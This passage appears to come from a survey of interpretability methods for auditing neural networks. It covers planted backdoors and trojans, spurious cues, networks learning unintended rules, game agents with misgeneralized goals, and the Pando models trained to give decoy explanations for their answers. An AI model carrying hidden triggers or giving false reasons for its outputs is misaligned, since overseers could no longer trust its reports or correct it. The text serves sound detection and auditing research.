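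The other 14 had subtler faults. Six contained a backdoor that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most one percentage point but brought it close to zero when the trigger was present. In four, between 10% and 100% of the training images had the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner, a spurious cue the network could rely on. Three were trained without images from one of the 1,000 classes, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

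Denain and Steinhardt tested four attribution methods and one method of a different type. A Caricature is a synthetic image, optimised to excite one layer of the network in the same way as the original photograph, so that a viewer can see what the layer responds to. For each method and photograph, they computed an anomaly score:

score = (average distance from the suspect's picture to the 12 reference pictures) / (average distance between two reference pictures).

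The distance is a standard measure of how different two images look to people. Each network's score was averaged over 50 ordinary photographs, and for Caricatures over seven layers as well. A method counted as detecting a network if that network's average score was higher than that of every reference network.

Suppose there are only three reference networks, with made-up distances. On one photograph, the reference pictures are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 apart, an average of 0.25. The suspect's picture is 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 from them, an average of 0.35, so its score is 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4. Each reference network is scored by its picture's average distance from the other two. These averages are 0.225, 0.25 and 0.275, which give scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The suspect's score is higher than all three, so the method detects it. A suspect at distances of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 would score 1.04 and pass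 as normal.

Dividing by the spread among sound networks matters because two sound networks never produce identical pictures. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

| Anomaly | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shape bias | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
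| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method detected the smoothed and shape-biased networks, but an ordinary accuracy test would have detected those too. No method detected the network trained on blurred faces or the three with a missing class. The missing-class failures are harder to excuse, because each of those networks gets every image of its missing class wrong, which a breakdown of test accuracy by class would show. The 50 photographs probably included none from the missing classes.

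Integrated Gradients detected one of the six backdoored networks (17%), which is close to chance. Another normal network would score higher than all 12 normal networks about one time in 13, so testing six more would produce about 0.5 false alarms on average. Denain and Steinhardt did not set aside additional normal networks to measure this rate directly.

Some of the other results depend on the distance measure or the layers used. Guided Backpropagation caught four backdoored networks originally, but one with one alternative distance measure and five with another. With these alternative measures, it also caught one of the three networks with a missing class. Caricatures caught all six backdoored networks only when the score combined all seven layers. With a single layer, they caught between zero and five, depending on the layer.

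Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy. Real networks differ in architecture and training settings as well as random seed, and this extra variation among normal networks would hide more faults. They therefore regard failing the test as strong evidence against a method and passing it as weak evidence in its favour.

### When the trigger is in the picture

Denain and Steinhardt got very different results from the same networks in a second test, which they call localization. It measures whether the anomaly score is higher for 40 images on which the faulty network behaves abnormally, such as images with the backdoor trigger, than for 40 normal images. On the backdoored networks, all four attribution methods reached an AUROC of 94% to 100%. Integrated Gradients, which had missed five of the six backdoored networks when tested on ordinary photographs, scored 94% to 99%.

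This is the result we should expect from a dormant mechanism. An attribution map shows no sign of it until the trigger appears, and then the map changes completely. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from text. In a clean sentence, a backdoored classifier's attribution falls mainly on the meaningful word "brilliant". When the trigger word "entirely" is added to the sentence, the attribution moves to that word.

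An auditor who already has images with the trigger would see the wrong answers even without the map, but the map can indicate which part of the image caused the error.

Caricatures showed the opposite pattern. They detected every backdoored network from ordinary photographs, but at most layers they were poor at picking out the images with the trigger. Real backdoors are evidently not as well hidden as the one in the toy model C, whose gradient on ordinary inputs matched the sound model's exactly. Training on poisoned images also changes the network's activations on clean images, and a picture built from a whole layer's activations can show this change. Half of the backdoored networks had the trigger in 30% to 50% of their training images, far more than an attacker would need, though Caricatures also detected the one with 1%. Such a detection is evidence that something about the training was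 unusual, but it doesn't identify the trigger or even establish that there is one.

The spurious cue differs from a backdoor in that the network may still check for it when it is absent. Integrated Gradients detected all four of these networks from photographs without the printed number, possibly because the bottom right corner still influenced their outputs. This would fit the distinction between an alternative rule, which is active on ordinary inputs, and a dormant mechanism. But Grad-CAM detected only one of the four, so not every method detects an active rule.

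Localization also failed on some faults. For the missing classes, only two of the 33 AUROC values were above 70%, even though the abnormal images came from the class that the network had never seen. The network was bound to misclassify these images, but its maps for them usually looked no more unusual than its maps for other photographs.

### Spurious cues that nobody has pointed out

A planted printed number is a convenient stand-in for a more common fault, in which a network picks up an accidental clue from its training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified the bare backgrounds with 97% accuracy. The attribution maps highlighted the background. The researchers compared each method's maps with an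 ideal map marking only the background, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.1. Under a looser standard, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own attributions for the bare background, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

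Other bugs were harder to see. The group flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled example with those from a network that had learned the correct label, finding a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. They also showed maps to 54 people acting as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers firmly rejected networks with flipped labels or randomized top layers, but because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. When a network relied on the background, many said the map highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended the network for sale. The testers thus relied on behaviour, which can't distinguish two networks that behave alike.

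In that experiment the images contained the cue. An auditor often doesn't know what the cue is, and may have no images that contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Their cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it predict the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

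They then measured three similarities between maps:

| Situation | What they compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The faulty network's map of an image with the tag, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | The faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without the tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
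| False alarm | The faulty and normal networks' maps of an image with the tag | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

These values are for the hand X-rays. The false-alarm values are high because the maps tend to highlight a visible tag even when the network ignores it. An auditor who saw such a map might judge a sound network faulty. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even when the cue was known.

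Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown cue. The middle row of the table supports this less well than one might expect, because a similarity of 0.37 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ. However, two normal networks might differ just as much, and the similarity measure doesn't adjust for this, unlike Denain and Steinhardt's ratio.

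Their experiment with 200 participants is more convincing. Each person rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group of them about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the network's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user names.

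Without a warning, people gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they saw any of the explanations. This drop was not enough for them to reject the network, and the influential training images lowered the normal network's rating by the same amount. With a warning, the median fell to 2 among people who saw TCAV explanations and stayed at 3 for the other two types. TCAV is good at confirming a suspected fault, but it cannot reveal one that nobody suspects, because it tests only concepts that somebody has already thought of. When the researchers left the cue out of the list of concepts, TCAV's results for the faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

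*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure of how well any type of explanation reveals a spurious cue that the user does not know about, and finds that some types may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, since a statistical measure can detect differences between sets of explanations that a person looking at a few maps would miss.

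### Constructing the trigger from the network

If a backdoor is invisible until its trigger appears, an auditor who doesn't have the trigger could try to construct it. Feature synthesis is one way to try this. It starts from an arbitrary image or patch and repeatedly adjusts it to make the network more confident in a chosen class. Unlike attribution, it doesn't require images that contain the trigger.

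In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues built a benchmark to compare the two approaches. They planted 12 backdoors, or trojans, in a ResNet-50. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face, and four to a visual style, such as a jaguar's coat spread over the whole image. The other four responded to an object that occurred naturally in the photograph. For example, the network classified an image containing a fork as a cicada. The backdoors lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

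They gave the attribution methods the easier task, with images that already contained a patch. For each of 16 methods, they measured how well the map matched the patch's true position and compared the result with an edge detector's. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records the effect on the output, consistently beat the edge detector. This result is compatible with the AUROC values close to 100% that Denain and Steinhardt found on backdoors, because the tests measure different things. A map can change dramatically when the trigger appears without outlining it accurately.

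For feature synthesis, the group tested seven existing methods and two new ones. Each method produced ten images per trojan, and 100 people per method tried to choose the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly 47% of the time on average with the best method, which perturbs an image generator to produce adversarial patches, and did no better than guessing with the worst. Showing people the images from all nine methods raised the average only to 49%.

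Recognition rates varied widely between triggers. With all nine methods, people recognised the fork 88% of the time and the smiley face 70%, but each of the four styles 12% or less. Feature synthesis can therefore expose some dormant mechanisms that ordinary images cannot, and it works best when the trigger is a compact object.

The benchmark also made the task easier in other ways. Each method was told which of the 1,000 classes the trojan produced, and people only had to recognise the trigger in a list. Every question involved a real trojan, so nobody could raise a false alarm about a network without one.

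In part of a later competition, entrants had to identify secret triggers without a list of options, using any method. The triggers belonged to four more trojans in the same ResNet-50, and all were natural objects. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two others named three, and the last named one. Both winning methods compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One ranked concepts by how much more the trojaned network responded to them than an ordinary ImageNet network did. In the survey part of the competition, an entry set a new record for helping people recognise triggers, but people still could not recognise the triggers that were visual styles.

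### Work since 2025

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, the largest programme on trojan detection, in 2019. The programme ended with a report in January 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). TrojAI's teams developed two main ways of examining a finished model. The first looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a set of reference models, but the signal is weaker in large ones. The second, trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger from the model, much like feature synthesis. It needs far more computation, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests.

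TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. For example, a network that has learned to associate cows with grass can be fooled with grass, and an attacker could exploit that like a planted trigger. Natural trojans complicate detection because a search for triggers may find one in a model that nobody has tampered with. The trigger would be a real weakness, but not evidence of sabotage. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, since there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

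*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images. This exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution had missed. However, the method requires the training data, which an organisation that obtains a model from someone else often doesn't have.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) examines individual inputs for signs that a backdoor is active, as the defender does in Christiano and colleagues' game. It uses a set of trusted clean images, 2,500 in the experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In the comparison with similar detectors, each detector's alarm threshold is set to the value that gave the best results. Anyone using a detector in practice would have to choose the threshold without having seen the attack, so the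 reported results are an upper limit on real performance.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses attribution to guide edits to networks that rely on spurious cues. Part of its evidence is that the edited networks' attribution maps resemble the maps for clean images. Maps have often looked normal for faulty networks, so a better check is whether adding the cue still changes the prediction.

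Most tests of interpretability tools now use language models. *Would this change your answer?* describes the auditing game as a prominent evaluation method. One such game in 2025 used image classifiers again, this time in pairs.

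## Networks that learn different rules from the same data

The researchers in the image-classifier studies knew each network's flaw because they had planted it. But networks can also differ without anyone interfering if training is underspecified, meaning that the data fit two rules equally well. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of networks in this situation and then tried to tell from each network's internals which rule it had learned.

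### Counting or nesting

Their main networks labelled strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, and two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that each closing parenthesis has its own opening parenthesis earlier in the string. The string `())(` is valid under the counting rule but invalid under the nesting rule.

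| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has two opening and two closing parentheses, so it is valid under the counting rule. It is invalid under the nesting rule because the third symbol is a closing parenthesis with no open parenthesis to match.

The training strings satisfied either both rules or neither. For example, `(())` is valid under both and `()))` is invalid under both. The off-distribution test used 1,000 strings like `())(`, which satisfy only the counting rule. A network that counts accepts all of them, and a network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

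They trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) with one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied the random seeds and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks weights the network doesn't need during training. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On the off-distribution strings, 66 networks accepted everything and 28 rejected at least 90%. Many of the others came close to following one rule or the other, but the three-layer networks varied widely. Changing only a random seed sometimes changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

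None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule. On the off-distribution strings, 18 of them followed a third rule, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. That rule would be right on only about 75% of ordinary strings, so these networks must use something else on those. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned this rule early in training and later learned to override it, but only on ordinary strings. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which fits this explanation. If they are right, a dormant mechanism can arise without anyone planting it.

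### Reading the rule from ordinary strings

An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position in the text, which determines how much information it takes from that position. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of the string, where the network produces its output. They called a position a violation if the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In the string `()))`, positions 3 and 4 are violations.

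A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on the other positions, whichever are higher. For example, weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.35 on `()))` qualify because the violations, which are the last two positions, get at least 0.35 and the other positions get less. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

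A network can count parentheses without tracking violations, so a hierarchical head suggests that the network has learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on ordinary strings rejected most of the off-distribution strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the off-distribution strings had such a head.

The group also tested predictions on held-out networks, which they had not used to fit the predictor. They compared the hierarchical-head test with two alternatives. One was a standard classifier that used five summary statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight, and no information about violations. The other used only the training settings. The table gives each method's AUROC for identifying the networks that follow the nesting rule.

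| Predictor | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out networks from a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 85% | 73% |
| Five attention statistics | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings only | 95% | 54% |

When the held-out networks came from familiar settings, looking inside them was less useful than knowing how they had been trained. The one-layer networks also made this test easier, since none of them had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. The second column is more informative because it covers networks trained with a new combination of settings. For these networks, the training settings were almost useless as a predictor, but the attention patterns still had some predictive value.

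The second experiment used 79 language models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. In a sentence such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb is also the auxiliary of the main clause, so a model that moves either one to the front produces the same question. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does". A model that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

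Here the group looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. They found such a head in 59 models. Judging from the published figures, about 45 of these followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without the head. In held-out tests, the head's AUROC was 76%.

Li and colleagues call this a main-auxiliary-detecting head, but in ordinary sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one too, so the head may just be finding the first auxiliary, as the other rule requires. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with a translation model whose training text mentions male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish might represent "doctor",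 which would be a bias, or "male", which would not. Both labels fit every ordinary sentence, so only sentences from outside the training distribution can show which is right.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Interpretability researchers usually check an explanation by ablation, which means disabling a component to see whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues made every head in the parentheses networks spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effects were much larger on the off-distribution strings and depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a network had.

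A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head, which is far more common, attends to violations if the last position in the string is a violation and to non-violations otherwise. Networks with either type tend to follow the nesting rule. Ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads worse at rejecting the off-distribution strings, but it made networks with sign-matching heads better at it, which means the sign-matching heads had been suppressing the nesting rule even though their presence predicts it.

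This may happen because of how the test strings are built. Every off-distribution string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the positions without violations in these strings, where the network needs to detect the violations. The group suggests that these heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They are probably not leftovers from early training, because weight decay makes them more common.

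This result depends on how the heads are classified. About a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on ordinary strings attend to violations on off-distribution strings instead. When the group classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, ablating either type tended to reduce off-distribution accuracy. The suppression appeared when they classified heads by their behaviour on off-distribution strings, which an auditor may not have. In the question-formation models, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect for either kind of sentence.

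Whether or not this classification is right, causal tests on ordinary strings can miss mechanisms that matter elsewhere. Across the parentheses networks, the effect of ablation on ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.24 with its effect on off-distribution accuracy. An auditor who ablated the heads on ordinary strings would conclude that their attention patterns hardly matter, which is wrong for the strings on which the networks differ. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the loss on ordinary strings but become unreliable elsewhere. They conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

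They also argue that an explanation can be useful for prediction even if it fails a causal test, much as a doctor can use a symptom to predict the course of a disease without believing the symptom causes it. This is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know what a model will do. But a correlation found in one group of networks may not hold in another, and the drop from 85% to 73% shows some of this risk even among networks trained on the same task.

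### Predicting when one model will be wrong

Causal evidence did better on a different prediction problem. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a single model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a given unusual prompt correctly. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two limits.

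Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that researchers believe the model uses on ordinary prompts. They find the part of the activations that carries one of the algorithm's intermediate results. For a new prompt, they copy that part of its activations into the model's runs on several prompts it is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as they should under the algorithm, the model has probably computed the intermediate result correctly on the new prompt, and its answer is probably right.

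The researchers compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. On ordinary price questions, a probe on the last word of the prompt had an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 90.7% for counterfactual simulation. When they changed the currency format, the probe's AUROC fell to 62.7%, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 85.6%. Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of ten off-distribution tests. The probe had evidently learned signs of a correct answer that were reliable only in the familiar format.

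This result need not conflict with the parentheses study, where heads that opposed a rule still predicted it, because the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues compared networks, so any internal feature that accompanies a rule could help predict it. Huang and colleagues compared prompts within one network, where prediction depends on whether a known computation has failed. Even there, a strong causal effect was not enough for good prediction. Some early-layer activations strongly influenced the output but were poor predictors of whether the answer was correct, possibly because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

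Counterfactual simulation is useful when nobody knows the right answer to a prompt. It doesn't identify which of two rules a model follows, and it requires prior knowledge of how the model does the task. The researchers knew little beyond the shared question format for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On ordinary MMLU questions, the method had no clear advantage over the model's confidence.

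### Simplified explanations

People can rarely follow every number in a network, so analysts study a simplified version of it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such a version still behaves like the original on inputs from outside the training distribution. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were almost perfectly accurate on bracket patterns absent from training, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

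The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. First, they kept only the few directions in which the vectors that determine attention vary most across training strings. With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on ordinary strings. On unfamiliar bracket patterns, it often failed where the original succeeded, so an analyst relying on it would have underestimated the original network's performance. Second, they sorted the same vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. This version also matched the original less well on unfamiliar patterns than on ordinary strings.

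The third method put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so the same analyst would have been too optimistic about the original. This kind of error is worse for an audit because it makes the network look sounder than it is.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that simplifying a network's activations can remove a feature the network needs. The network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variation in its activations, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four directions. The amount of variation a feature causes is therefore a poor guide to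 whether the network needs it.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained on Java code. They simplified one attention head that helped the network copy names from earlier in a function. When the next character belonged to a repeated name, the simplified and original networks agreed 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. The gap was smaller for predictions that depended mainly on nearby characters, and no clear gap appeared on Java functions with deeper nesting. Simplified explanations therefore don't always fail on inputs unlike the training data, but agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't show when they will.

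The same concern applies to the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to web text. They argue that researchers should judge an explanation partly by whether it predicts failures that nobody has yet observed.

### Barriers between models

It is also possible to compare networks through their weights, without explaining what any component does. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, mixed the weights of two trained networks, θA and θB, in varying proportions:

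θ = α·θA + (1 − α)·θB, with α between 0 and 1.

The researchers measured the loss (a measure of error) of each mixture on ordinary test examples. If the loss rises between the two networks, there is a barrier between them. The researchers used the largest rise on any stretch of the line as the distance between the two networks, and grouped the networks by this distance.

They applied this to 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, each fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A network that only checks for shared words would get the second pair wrong. The copies differed only in their random seeds, but they formed two groups with barriers between them, the smaller of which had 12 networks. Average accuracy on ordinary pairs was 84.4% in the larger group and 83.9%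 in the smaller one. On pairs designed to catch networks that rely on shared words, the averages were 30.1% and 9.6%.

The grouping used no off-distribution data, so in this case ordinary examples and the weights contained information about the networks' different rules. However, neither group had learned the intended rule. Networks in the larger group were still wrong on most of the difficult pairs and tended to use a different shortcut based on shared phrases.

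On a second task, recognising paraphrases, the two groups differed more clearly in their ordinary scores than on the off-distribution test, so the barrier on this task may partly reflect a difference in general quality. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, showed no clear groups.

Two models can also follow different rules without a barrier between them. In the toy example at the start, model A outputs x1 and model B outputs x2. An equal mixture of their weights outputs (x1 + x2)/2, which is correct on every ordinary input because x1 and x2 are always equal there, so there is no barrier between A and B. An auditor could therefore treat a barrier as a reason to investigate, but not treat its absence as reassurance.

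### Inside agents with the wrong goal

For game-playing agents, "goal" is closer to its everyday meaning. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level had an actor that chose its moves and a critic, trained together with the actor, that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic would be a natural place for an auditor to look for the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 game images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Gradient maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. These results suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

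The researchers tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. This one went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Examining the critic correctly showed that it placed little value on the coin, but led to the wrong conclusion about the actor's goal. Only an off-distribution experiment revealed that mistake.

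Behaviour can also be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, but this is little evidence of even partial success, because a baseline agent achieved 55.50%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication of the original experiment, placing training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level.

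Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of another of Langosco and colleagues' agents more closely. During training, this agent had always found cheese in the top-right corner region of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths divided, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Which goal the agent pursues depends partly on how close the cheese is, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes it well.

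The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activations marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influenced the agent mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

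The researchers could also steer the agent by raising one of that layer's 32,768 activations, at a chosen place on the channel's map of the maze. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the cheese was more effective at steering the agent than editing all 11 channels, which implies that the network had other ways of tracking the cheese.

This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese and uses that representation, but it doesn't show which goal the agent will pursue. An auditor who found the cheese channels might conclude that the agent had learned the intended goal, even though it also heads for the corner in many mazes. To learn how the agent trades off the two goals, the researchers had to watch it in mazes where they conflicted.

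### The need for known examples

Li and colleagues could define a hierarchical head because they already knew that nesting was one of the possible rules. They could show that these heads predict behaviour because they had hundreds of networks and a set of strings that revealed each network's rule. The classifier based on attention statistics didn't require a definition of a violation, but it had to be trained on networks whose rules were known. Mini and colleagues likewise started with an agent already known to misbehave, and Juneja and colleagues needed specially written sentences to find out what their groups meant.

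An auditor with one finished model usually has no such population and doesn't know the candidate rules. Internal signs are most useful when nobody has inputs on which the rules disagree, but then signs found in networks with known rules must also work on a network whose rule is unknown. The parentheses study tested this only for new training settings on the same task. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to be less informative in larger models, where no single head may matter much.

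Researchers can create many language models with known rules by planting the rules themselves, as Zhong and colleagues did for the 720 models in *Pando*.

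## Whether a tool reads the task or the model

To learn which rule a model follows, an auditor needs an explanation that would have been different if the model had followed another rule on the same task. Suppose a tool shows that a model deciding whether to buy a car represents the car's brand, price and condition. Any model that can read a description of a car probably represents these, whatever it bases its decision on. To find out which tools can identify a model's rule, researchers need many models that perform the same task by different known rules, such as those *Pando* provides.

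### Predicting hidden rules

Each Pando model answers yes or no to one of three questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. The input has ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price. The model's hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. One of the simplest trees gives yes for every used car and no for every new one.

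Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small open language model from Google, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of held-out examples. There were 20 models for every combination of question, number of fields and type of explanation, for a total of 720 models.

A third of the models learned to give a truthful reason after each answer, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to give a reason from a decoy rule that shares no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

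The auditor is a language model that is given ten random inputs with the target model's answers, and usually one tool's output on the same inputs. It writes down the rule it infers, and a second language model applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The auditor's accuracy is the share of the target's answers to those new inputs that the second model predicts correctly. Only the tool output varies between auditors, so any difference in accuracy should come from the tool.

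Models with different rules give different answers to many of the 90 new inputs, which are ordinary ones, so an auditor with unlimited queries could tell the models apart without any tool. The limit of ten queries simulates a real audit, in which the auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Because the rules are active on every input, the benchmark tests whether tools can identify alternative rules, not whether they can detect dormant mechanisms.

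### The elicitation confounder

A white-box tool can appear to help an auditor even when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. They argue that it affects many earlier evaluations, including AuditBench, a collection of models with implanted behaviours, because those evaluations neither control what the model reveals about itself nor limit the number of queries.

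They also proved a bound on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten inputs and answers, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always sees X as well. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X.

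The proof starts from the best guess without the tool, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|, where p is the probability of "yes". The tool's output changes p, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then bounds this average change in terms of the mutual information.

For example, suppose p is 0.6, and the tool's output moves it to 0.9 half the time and to 0.3 the other half. Accuracy rises from 60% to the average of 90% and 70%, which is 80%. The average change in p is 0.3. The mutual information is about 0.205 nats, which gives a bound of 0.32, well above the actual gain of 0.20.

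The bound is most useful when the mutual information is zero, as when the model has truthfully stated its whole rule. V and X then determine Y, so no tool can improve the prediction. Otherwise the bound is loose. It permits a gain of five percentage points once the tool supplies 0.005 units of information, less than 1% of what a yes-or-no answer can carry. It also applies only to ideal predictors, and a real auditor can do worse with more information if it is distracting.

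### What the tools added

The table gives the auditor's accuracy, averaged over the three questions and the four rule sizes. The last column is an F1 score for how well the auditor identified the fields in the rule, using the models without explanations. F1 combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that were named.

| What the auditor received besides the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation | Fields identified (F1) |
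|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
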